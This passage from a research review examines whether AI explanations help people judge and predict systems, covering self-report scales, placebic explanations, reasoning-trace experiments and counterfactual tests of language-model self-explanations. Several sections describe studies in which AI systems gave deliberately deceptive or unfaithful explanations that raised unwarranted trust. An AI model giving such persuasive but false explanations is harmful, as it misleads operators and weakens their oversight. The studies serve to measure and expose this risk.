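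Schuff and colleagues reduced 60 candidate items to six with the help of experts, interviews and a trial with 200 people. As part of validating the scale, they checked whether the six items measure the same thing. They do, since people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the rest (Cronbach's alpha was .96, out of a maximum of 1). The answers were so closely related that the three pairs of items hardly differed in practice, and the researchers recommend using the average of all six.

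The second check tested whether ratings change when they should. Each participant saw one of five invented systems that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. Some systems were consistent and others partly random, and some participants saw more examples than others. Participants rated the most predictable system about two points higher than the most random one, but smaller differences between systems often produced no clear difference in ratings.

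These checks show that the scale measures a feeling consistently and that the feeling responds to large, visible differences between systems, but not that people with high scores can predict the system better than people with low scores.

### Felt and actual prediction of one classifier

Schuff and colleagues made that comparison in a second study, with another 200 people recruited online. The system judged whether a sentence from a restaurant review was positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. It was easy to explain and made systematic mistakes, such as judging "Not bad!" negative and "I don't like it!" positive. The explanations were faithful by design, because they displayed the word scores the system used. They showed how much each word counted, but not whether it counted toward positive or negative.

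The researchers divided 150 people equally among six groups. Two groups saw no explanations, two saw heatmaps over the words, and two saw the same information as bar charts. In each pair, one group could also type in sentences and see how the system judged them. Another 50 people saw no explanations and used a version of the system that added random noise to the word scores, with a medium amount for half of them and a high amount for the other half.

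Every participant studied 20 sentences with the system's outputs, some repeated so that people could notice any inconsistency. They then predicted the system's outputs for 20 new sentences and filled in questionnaires on how predictable the system felt, SIPA, trust and how much they enjoy thinking. The ordinary version of the system was wrong on half the sentences in each set, so people could not predict its outputs well by judging the reviews for themselves.

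People who saw explanations as heatmaps rated the system about 0.3 points more predictable than people who saw bar charts, in a statistical model that held their trust and SIPA scores fixed. This difference seems to have depended on not being able to try out sentences, because the model's estimates show no advantage for heatmaps among people who did try them. Ratings were also about 0.2 points higher with heatmaps than with no explanation, but that difference was less clear (*p* = .06).

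Format had no significant effect on how many outputs people predicted correctly, but with only 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a useful effect. The estimated accuracy of people with heatmaps was about 5 percentage points higher than that of people without explanations, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

Noise, by contrast, clearly reduced correct predictions, by about 15 points at either noise level according to the model's coefficients, but made no detectable difference to how predictable the system felt. Some of the fall in accuracy was unavoidable, since nobody can fully predict a partly random system, but people should then have felt less able to predict it.

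The same scale had detected randomness when the task was sorting shapes. Schuff and colleagues suggest that familiar sentences let people fall back on their own reading of a review, which gave them an illusion of understanding the system. People could not do this with coloured shapes. This fits Yang and colleagues' theory that people initially expect an AI to decide as they would. A simpler possibility is that people had few chances to notice the randomness, because they could see it directly only when a sentence was repeated.

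The 200 people gave an average rating of 5.39 out of 7 for how well they felt they could predict the system, so most felt fairly able to predict it. But the correlation between their ratings and how many predictions they got right was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Whether the scale is predictive

Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that people with higher felt predictability were moderately more accurate (*p* = .01). People with higher trust were less accurate. Both results come from a generalised additive model, which estimates how accuracy changes with each of several measures while the others stay fixed, and allows each relationship to be a curve.

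Both results are compatible with a correlation near zero because people who find a system predictable also tend to trust it (*r* = .56). Suppose accuracy rises by 2 points for each step up in felt predictability and falls by 3 points for each step up in trust. If people one step higher in felt predictability are also half a step higher in trust, they gain 2 points and lose 1.5. Their accuracy is only half a point higher, so the plain correlation would be close to zero.

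A manager could learn little from the loan officer's report that she finds the system highly predictable. He would have to compare her with colleagues who trust the system equally, and even then he could expect only a modest difference in accuracy. Nobody has yet checked whether the statistical model predicts the accuracy of people outside the sample.

The result is also statistically fragile. Schuff and colleagues stress that felt predictability predicted accuracy but accuracy did not predict felt predictability (*p* = .14). In ordinary linear models controlling for the same variables, the two tests would give the same *p*-value, so the difference must come from the curves the models fitted, and it may not appear in another sample. Hase and Bansal found no reliable link between ratings of explanations and correct predictions, and Baer and colleagues found mostly weak ones. The new result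 is a reason to repeat the study, but it does not justify using the scale in place of a test.

### Explanations that carry no information

People who feel that they understand a system better after seeing an explanation may be responding to what it told them or just to receiving an explanation at all. Drug trials handle a similar problem by giving some patients an inert pill. The equivalent here is a *placebic explanation*, which has the form of a reason but conveys no information, such as "The system declined this application because of the result of its assessment."

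The idea comes from an experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. An experimenter asked 120 people who were about to use a university library's photocopier to let him or her go first. Some heard no reason, some heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies", and some heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if he or she had more.

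| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than no reason at all when it was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a familiar request without thinking about it, unless agreeing takes some effort.

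The evidence is limited for such a famous study. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people, so the rise from 60 to 93 per cent means that five more people agreed. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found that later papers often cite the result without scepticism. Its search for replications found four studies by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), which repeated part of the experiment to examine whether such compliance is mindless. The result for big favours also matters for operators, because a loan officer who has to answer for a bad loan may read a reason more carefully than someone giving up a minute at a photocopier.

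*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten were told that the app used the details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and were shown how certain it was of each recommendation.

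Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data. Eight agreed in the placebic group and six in the group with real explanations. Trust ratings were also generally higher in both groups with explanations. The app recommended salad for lunch, and four people in each group with explanations chose it, compared with nobody in the group without.

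Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and did not test these results statistically. The app had no working algorithm, so they also could not check anyone's understanding against its behaviour. Their lasting contribution is the argument that experiments should include a group that receives placebic explanations. If real explanations do better than no explanation but no better than placebic ones, the improvement can't be attributed to their content.

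Placebic explanations have to sound reasonable to work. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people in an image classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. An empty explanation may still raise people's opinion of a system if it reads smoothly.

### Satisfaction compared with test scores

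*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, December 2025) reports a larger experiment that included a test. In it, 189 people in the United States decided when imaginary individuals and couples should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them, so the best age depends on lifespan and, for couples, on both partners' entitlements.

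Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each one. One group of 63 got no explanation. A second group got placebic explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. A third got what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that this person will live long and should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten new cases without explanations and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

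On the test, people who had seen actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years in the placebic group and 2.87 in the group without explanations. Placebic explanations didn't help, and the actionable group was clearly more accurate than the placebic group. The actionable group's advantage over the group without explanations was less certain, because the difference was significant for the bonuses people earned but not for their average error.

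Participants then rated their agreement with nine statements, which formed three scores. Satisfaction with the AI agent was practically the same whether its explanations had been placebic or actionable. It was also almost unrelated to test error (*r* = −.07). A developer who measured only satisfaction would have found no difference between explanations that helped people and ones that did not.

The other two scores did correlate with performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (*r* = −.39) and rated the explanations as more helpful (*r* = −.32). But participants had seen their error after every test case, so they already knew how they had done when they gave these ratings. One of the statements about practice was that it had prepared them well for the test, and agreeing with that is close to reporting a good result. By contrast, two of the three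 statements about the agent were about enjoyment, which people can feel whether or not they learn anything.

Shymanski and colleagues therefore show that enjoying an AI agent is a poor sign of having learned from it, but not that people's ratings are always unrelated to how well they do. The study also counted all the system's answers as correct, so its test could not separate knowledge of pensions from knowledge of the system.

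### What self-reports are good for

It can still be useful to ask people how well they understand a system. Schuff and colleagues defend self-reports by analogy with research on teaching. In an experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), students learned more from classes in which they took an active part than from lectures, but felt that they had learned less. The researchers concluded that students mistook the extra effort for a sign that they were learning badly. A test alone would have shown that the active classes worked, but not why students might resist them.

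For operators, the more worrying mismatch is false confidence, which researchers can detect only by comparing questionnaire responses with test results. Chromik and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each prediction. The online group was more confident on average than the moderated group, although its predictions were further from the system's.

Suppose two loan officers both rate their understanding of an AI system at 6 out of 7, but one correctly predicts 18 of its 20 recommendations and the other only 11. The prediction test reveals a difference that their ratings don't. Comparing the second officer's rating with her score also shows that she doesn't know she has a problem, so she is unlikely to ask for training or to double-check the system when she should. A third officer might predict 18 correctly but rate her understanding at 2, and she may waste time checking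 recommendations she already understands.

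## When do explanations raise trust without helping people judge the system?

False confidence does the most damage when an AI system is wrong and its operator accepts the output. A bank that shows its loan officers heatmaps needs to know whether the heatmaps make officers more likely to accept correct recommendations, mistaken ones, or both.

### Better decisions with poorer judgement

Discrimination has a simple measure:

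discrimination = percentage of right outputs accepted − percentage of wrong outputs accepted

An officer who accepts everything scores 0, and one who tosses a coin to decide scores about 0. An officer who accepts every correct output and no wrong ones scores 100 points.

Suppose the loan system gives the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. Explanations raise the share of right recommendations the officer accepts from 70 to 85 per cent, and the share of wrong ones she accepts from 40 to 60 per cent. She can only approve or decline each application, so she makes the right decision whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation.

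| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 56 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 76 |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 25 points |

She has become worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, yet she makes eight more correct decisions. Because the system is usually right, accepting more recommendations of both kinds gains her 12 correct decisions and loses her only 4. If the explanations had persuaded her to accept every recommendation, she would not be distinguishing good ones from bad ones at all, but she would make 80 correct decisions. Accuracy can therefore improve through trust alone. A vendor could truthfully advertise the rise from 68 to 76 correct decisions, and the bank might wrongly conclude that its officers had learned to catch errors.

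With these acceptance rates, explanations improve her decisions only if the system is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If it were right on half the applications, explanations would lower her share of correct decisions from 65 per cent to 62.5. When the system is right exactly half the time, the percentage of correct decisions always equals 50 plus half the discrimination score, so nobody can do better merely by trusting the system more. This is one reason researchers often make the AI wrong half the time.

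### Exam answers that people could not check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, covering maths, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. A language model had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

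The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning trace, the text the model generated before answering. The third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots show. The fourth saw an explanation written afterward by a second model, which was told to explain why the answer was correct even when it was wrong. The fifth saw arguments both for and against the answer.

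| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | – |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 64.0% |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 72.4% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 56.5% |

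In Palod and colleagues' study, after-the-fact explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with any kind of explanation than with none, and the full trace helped as much as the arguments for and against. These figures support only part of the paper's conclusion that traces and after-the-fact explanations made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, and that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling the difference.

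People who saw the arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers, so these arguments would still suit a job in which accepting an error does more harm than rejecting a good output.

All these comparisons are uncertain. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so two groups could easily differ by as much as 14 points by chance. The share of wrong answers accepted rose 4 points with after-the-fact explanations and fell 7 points with the arguments for and against, and both changes are well within that margin. The margin for differences in discrimination is even wider.

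The last column of the table shows how often participants agreed that the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They rated the traces lowest and the after-the-fact explanations highest, even though the latter had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. But bad traces seem to have helped participants judge the answers. When participants found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36 per cent of the answers, and 67 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87 per cent and were correct 56 per cent of the time. Most of the unhelpful traces belonged to wrong answers. Readers may take rambling or contradictions in a trace as a warning, but a model told to defend the answer will leave them out.

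### More trust for the same score

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on reasoning traces. The researchers asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per problem and could question it as much as they liked. The researchers chose problems so that the AI would get five right and five wrong.

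| | Answer only | Summary of the trace | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in each answer (0 to 100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the first two groups is the clearest because both used the same model. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more but solved no more problems. The paper does not report how often people accepted the AI's right and wrong answers, so readers cannot calculate a discrimination score. But the AI was wrong on half the problems, so people who had become better at spotting its errors should have scored higher.

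The group that saw full traces scored worse, but the length of the traces may not be the reason. The AI answers this group saw came from a different, open model, because the makers of the first model release only summaries of its reasoning. Participants in this group also had to press a button to see the AI's final answer. Either difference could have lowered their scores.

Traces didn't reliably make people more confident, despite the paper's remark that they inflate confidence. Neither average confidence in each answer nor people's estimates of their own scores differed significantly between the groups. The full-trace group overestimated its score by 2.4 problems, compared with 1.7 in the answer-only group, because it solved fewer problems but gave similar estimates. In all three groups, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their actual scores (correlations of .07 to .10). People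 were slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones, by 5 to 7 points out of 100, and traces did not widen this gap.

Participants' comments suggest why a trace may raise trust without improving answers. In the full-trace group, about 35 per cent described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, while 21 per cent said they worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's reasoning. In the summary group, the figures were about 28 and 29 per cent.

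### What medical training changes

An operator who knows the task can check an explanation against what she sees. Two studies from 2024 found that this can help clinicians but can also mislead them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone (*p* = .013). The gain did not vary with how expert they considered themselves.

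In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 medical images, with three types of AI explanation and with none. Both the AI's advice and its explanations were sometimes wrong. Explanations helped when they were as correct or incorrect as the advice. Participants did worse when correct advice came with a largely incorrect explanation. When the advice was wrong, an explanation that described the image correctly led them to agree with the advice.

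This result also helps make sense of the reasoning traces. People can use an explanation to catch errors only if explanations of wrong outputs look different from explanations of right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system would be useful because it highlights punctuation marks whenever it is wrong.

Laypeople are less able to see such differences. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, by Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people took part, from laypeople to primary care physicians, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI. They diagnosed skin conditions from images with an AI system's help. Some saw only its prediction, some also saw an explanation written by a language model, and some saw pictures of similar conditions.

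*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), an article in the trade publication Digital Health Insights, reports that when the AI was right, predictions with written explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with written explanations and by 14.6 per cent with predictions alone. The article doesn't specify whether these are percentages or percentage points. Either way, accuracy fell by 6.5 more with explanations than without them when the AI was wrong, so the explanations would have helped laypeople tell right predictions from wrong ones only if they had added more than that to accuracy when the AI was right. The explanations also tended to make laypeople more confident in their answers, including wrong ones.

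Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 per cent with predictions alone and by 17.7 per cent with written explanations. This difference was not statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that physicians do best without explanations, although another trade article, HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, reports that they do. Explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could help in a clinic, where a doctor who knows she is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

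Training only partly protected people, according to Columbia DBMI. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the easiest for it to mislead. HospiMedica adds that participants often found vague explanations more convincing than specific ones, and relied on the AI more when they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

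Written explanations have also helped doctors catch errors. In a radiology study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), physicians who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 per cent more accurate than those who saw its standard output without an explanation (*p* = .040). They were 9.7 per cent more accurate than those whose explanation was a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might account for the findings (*p* = .004). The researchers attribute the benefit to physicians finding and correcting the model's errors.

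The trade article *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that a differential diagnosis, which lists possible conditions, made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions. This is surprising because it also presents alternatives, and people in the exam experiment accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But a list of conditions needn't give any reason to doubt the first one.

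### Explanations of random and false outputs

The exam and skin studies used AI systems built to answer the question. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) used a system that chose at random between two labels. The 162 participants believed they were helping to label data for a machine-learning system called SAL3. In each of eight tasks, they chose a label, saw SAL3's choice, and then kept or changed their own. The tasks were hard to judge, so participants could seldom tell that half of SAL3's labels were wrong.

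One group saw only SAL3's labels, while the other also saw explanations from an algorithm that produced a plausible justification for whatever label SAL3 had picked. The second group switched to SAL3's label significantly more often, was more confident in its final choices, and trusted the system more. This extra trust was unfounded because the system had no ability that could justify it. Everyone in the group had committed to an answer before seeing the explanation, so committing first does not fully protect people from a bad explanation.

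These explanations had the form of a reason, like the placebic explanations that Eiband and colleagues tested, but they also referred loosely to the data. Sadeghi and colleagues concluded that this was enough to create unwarranted trust.

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that argued for false conclusions. The 1,192 participants rated how likely 20 news headlines or trivia statements were to be true. They then saw whether an AI had classified each one as true or false, and could revise their rating. Some also saw a reason for the classification, written by the language model GPT-3. About half the classifications were deliberately wrong.

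In one experiment, deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines, and reduced belief in true ones, more than wrong classifications without explanations did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not reliably less likely to be misled, but participants were less convinced when the reason did not logically support the conclusion. The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so the results are better evidence of what a skilled deceiver could do than of how an ordinary tool behaves.

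Some of the trivia items may also have been mislabeled. An example in the paper labels "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If that item was in the experiment, participants who believed the "deceptive" explanation were right. This would not affect the results for news headlines.

In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an experiment with 68 people, correct reasoning raised participants' trust and their confidence in their decisions, but so did wording that expressed certainty. Trusting a system more when its reasoning is correct can help people catch errors, but responding to a confident tone can help only if the system sounds less certain when it is wrong.

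### Why two ratings cannot show understanding

Some researchers hope that explanations raise trust by helping people understand the system. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, examined this with 128 people, who looked at seven charts and heatmaps of the kind this report describes. They saw each one on its own and with a language model's written explanation. After each viewing, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the predictive model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

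The text raised average felt understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect on one measure passes through another:

1. The text raised felt understanding by 0.351 points.
2. For each extra point by which a person's felt understanding rose, trust rose by about 0.682 points.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.239 points of extra trust associated with the rise in felt understanding.
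4. The total rise in trust was 0.255 points, which leaves 0.016 unaccounted for, an amount indistinguishable from zero.

People's feeling of understanding therefore accounted statistically for nearly all the extra trust. An earlier run with 63 people and a different language model gave much the same result, so the pattern is probably not due to chance.

But nobody in the experiment had to predict an output or find an error. If a person gives higher ratings across the board because she likes the fluent text, her ratings of trust and understanding will rise together, and her extra trust will look like a result of understanding even if she has learned nothing. The results would also look much the same if people felt that they understood the model because they already trusted it. The researchers varied the text, but they could not vary understanding while keeping everything else the same.

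Fernandes and colleagues had a similar problem explaining why people overestimated their own scores. Trust appeared to explain part of the effect of reasoning traces, but when the researchers added ratings of how interesting and exciting the chatbot was, the contribution of trust shrank by half and was no longer significant. In Truss and colleagues' study, adding a rating of enjoyment might have reduced the contribution of felt understanding in the same way.

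The text could also have raised trust directly. Participants read in one explanation that heatmaps had helped factory inspectors detect 93 per cent of defects, up from 82 per cent. A reader might reasonably trust a system more after learning that, without understanding any better how it works.

Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results could reflect an illusion of understanding just as well as real understanding, and they recommend checking comprehension, error detection and reliance in high-stakes settings. Other studies give reason to suspect an illusion. Schuff and colleagues, for example, found almost no correlation between how well people felt they could predict a system and how well they actually predicted it.

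### Explanations that lower trust or make checking cheap

Sadeghi and colleagues propose that the effect of explanations on trust depends on whether people can judge the output for themselves. When people can't, they look for other grounds to trust it, such as a plausible explanation. People who can judge the output may ignore the explanation. In one experiment on apartment prices, where the model used only two facts about each apartment, explanations made almost no difference to trust.

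An explanation can also lower trust by revealing a fault. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted a classifier less after learning that it recognised wolves only by the snow behind them. That drop was justified, but participants in a study by Nourani and colleagues underestimated an image classifier because its explanations made little sense to them. This can happen with a good system if it reaches the right answer from parts of an image that look irrelevant to a person, or if the method of drawing heatmaps misrepresents it. A fall in trust is therefore no better evidence of improved judgement than a rise.

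Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) give the best-known account of when explanations reduce overreliance, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. If an AI only names the exit of a large maze, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, and may prefer to accept it. If the AI draws the route, she can quickly see whether the line crosses a wall. Checking then takes much less effort than solving the maze, so people have less reason to accept the answer blindly.

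A page of reasoning about the same maze would be no help if reading it took as long as solving the maze. Similarly, the loan officer's heatmap shows that debt counted, but she still has to assess the whole application to know whether the recommendation is right. A note reading "income taken from page 2: £31,000" would be less impressive, but she could check page 2 and see within seconds that the system had misread the figure.

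Many outputs can't be checked at a glance the way a line across a maze can. Even a perfect account of how a system predicted that a borrower will repay would not show whether the prediction is right. Explanations can help expose mistakes in the inputs or the reasoning, but some wrong predictions will look just like correct ones until the borrower defaults.

### Trust on a track record

If an operator can neither check the outputs nor follow the explanations, she may do better to rely on the system's record. Her own judgement improves on the system's recommendations only if she rejects more faulty ones than sound ones. In the loan example, the officer catches 8 errors with explanations but also rejects 12 sound recommendations, so she would make four more correct decisions by accepting everything. Without explanations, she catches 12 errors and rejects 24 sound recommendations, so accepting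 everything would give her 12 more correct decisions.

This calculation counts all mistakes equally. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong recommendation costs the bank twice as much as rejecting a right one. Accepting everything then costs 40 units, because she accepts all 20 errors. Using her judgement with explanations costs 36, with 12 for the sound recommendations she rejects and 24 for the errors she accepts. Trusting the record is therefore reasonable if both kinds of mistake cost the same, but slightly wasteful if accepting an error costs twice as much.

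Explanation may also be too hard to be worth attempting. In the exam experiment, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 47 per cent of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and between 51 and 59 per cent when they also saw an explanation. People who judge answers this poorly should not overrule a system that is right nine times out of ten. Truong and colleagues' model supports a similar conclusion from the explainer's side, because the search for common ground can take longer than the explanation is worth. People who cannot solve the problem themselves would get more use from a clear account of how often the system is right, and on what sort of problem, than from its reasons.

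A track record is limited because it describes past cases. If a recession reduced the loan system's accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent, an officer who accepted everything would go from 80 correct decisions in 100 to 50. If acceptance rates stayed the same, an officer with explanations would go from 76 to 62.5, and one without them from 68 to 65. The officer without explanations, who had the worst results before the recession, would now have the best because she is better than the other two at telling the system's correct recommendations from its wrong ones. The bank might take a year or more to notice the change.

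A system's record can mislead even when the system hasn't changed. Suppose it is right on 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 50 per cent of self-employed ones. If two-thirds of applicants are salaried, its overall accuracy is 80 per cent. If the bank then opens a branch where two-thirds are self-employed, accuracy there will be only 65 per cent. The manager could have foreseen this from separate records for the two groups. But no record can cover a kind of applicant the bank has never dealt with, just as audits of adult doses could not help the hospital pharmacist with children's prescriptions.

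## Do a language model's explanations of itself help people predict it?

Suppose the bank replaces its loan system with a language model that reads each application, recommends a decision and writes a reason for it, so that the reason is now a self-explanation. Some experiments found that reasoning traces made people trust a model more without helping them judge its answers. The model's reasons may affect the loan officer in the same way, but they might still help her predict what it will do with the next applicant.

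Language models make this harder to test. The old system took a form with fixed fields, so an examiner could change the income and still have a sensible test case. A language model accepts any text, so someone has to decide which other inputs its explanation should help people predict the output for. That output may be a letter or a summary, and nobody could predict the exact wording. The model may also give randomly varying answers to the same question, and no explanation can help people predict that variation.

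A self-explanation can also be fluent without being faithful, because language models learn to explain from text in which people explain their own decisions.

### Precision and generality

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the counterfactual test to written explanations. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who distinguished *f*, *g* and *z*.) In its example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should infer that the model will also answer yes to "Can penguins fly?", even though penguins can't, because she is predicting the model's answer. If the model answers no, its explanation has misled her about how it behaves.

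The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might help with, usually ten.
3. People read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and decide what answer, if any, these imply for each related question.
4. The first model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the ones people inferred.

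People may use common sense in the third step. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will say pigs can use them, because people know that pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the researchers would drop that question. With yes/no questions on general knowledge, people found an implied answer to fewer than six in ten of the related questions. The researchers calculated two scores from the questions that remained:

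precision = share of remaining questions where the inferred answer matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

An explanation can be precise but apply to very few questions. "Muslims do not eat pork" is less general than "humans do not eat meat" because it helps with a narrower range of questions.

On the general-knowledge questions, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and between 81 and 84 per cent for GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. Precision was about the same whether a model wrote its reasoning before answering or justified the answer afterwards.

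Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent. Plausibility was almost unrelated to precision (correlations of .01 and .02). Different raters' scores correlated at about .38, so disagreement between raters probably doesn't fully explain the weak relationship. The researchers warned that training models to give explanations people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more precise.

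The researchers considered a precision of around 80 per cent low, but they had no baseline for how well readers could predict a model's related answers from its original answer alone. Those readers might have been right 60 per cent of the time, or 80, so the test doesn't show how much ordinary explanations help. Bad explanations did lower the score. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

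### Summaries and medical advice

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the test beyond yes/no answers. It splits each explanation into small pieces of information and checks for each piece separately, instead of asking readers to predict a whole output. For example, a model might explain that a news summary should include the key event and any quotations. If a new article contains both, a reader would expect both in the model's summary. Precision is the share of expected pieces that appear.

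Student annotators checked the outputs of GPT-4 Turbo. Precision was 81 to 89 per cent for news summaries but only 51 to 59 per cent for answers to patients' medical questions. Generality was also higher for news, at about 0.5 compared with 0.2 to 0.26 for the medical answers. An automated run with three other models also gave higher scores for news.

The researchers suggest that models explain skills, such as summarising, better than they explain answers that depend on stored knowledge. But they acknowledge that the test itself worked less well on medical questions. GPT-4 Turbo also split up the explanations, and did so correctly for 96 per cent of the news explanations but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. Good medical advice may also change sharply with one new detail. A model might tell a patient with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but if he mentions a caffeine supplement,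 it might tell him to stop taking it.

The high scores for news are weak evidence that the explanations helped, because almost any summary mentions the key event and readers would expect it even without an explanation. Like the 2023 study, this one had no baseline for measuring what the explanations added.

### A small gain for people and a large one for models

Hong and Roth supplied the missing baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). Like Hase and Bansal, they tested people in two phases. In the first, participants saw a yes/no question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second, they also saw the model's explanation of its original answer.

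The follow-up questions came from seven sources. Three were language models, as in the 2023 method. The other four were particular ways of altering the original question:

| Change | Original question | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Change an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin? |
| Replace a key term | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
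| Change a quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add context | Is this animal a good pet? | Given that it is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet? |

Two language models, acting as judges, took the same test. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points on average, and the stronger judge's by 15 to 16. The 28 human participants, all university students, saw only GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

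Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. A judge could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to choose yes or no. On one set of questions about GPT-4, explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 48 to 81 per cent, mainly because it guessed on 91 per cent of the questions instead of 57. Its guesses were right 84 per cent of the time without explanations and 88 per cent with them. If it had answered at random instead of declining, its accuracy would have risen from about 69 to 85 per cent, a gain of 16 points instead of 33, which would still be far more than people gained.

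Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently improved accuracy for both judges and people overstates the result for people. People's accuracy rose by two points, which chance could easily produce in a study of this size. The change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6 depending on the type of question, and people gained almost nothing on the questions that language models had written. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

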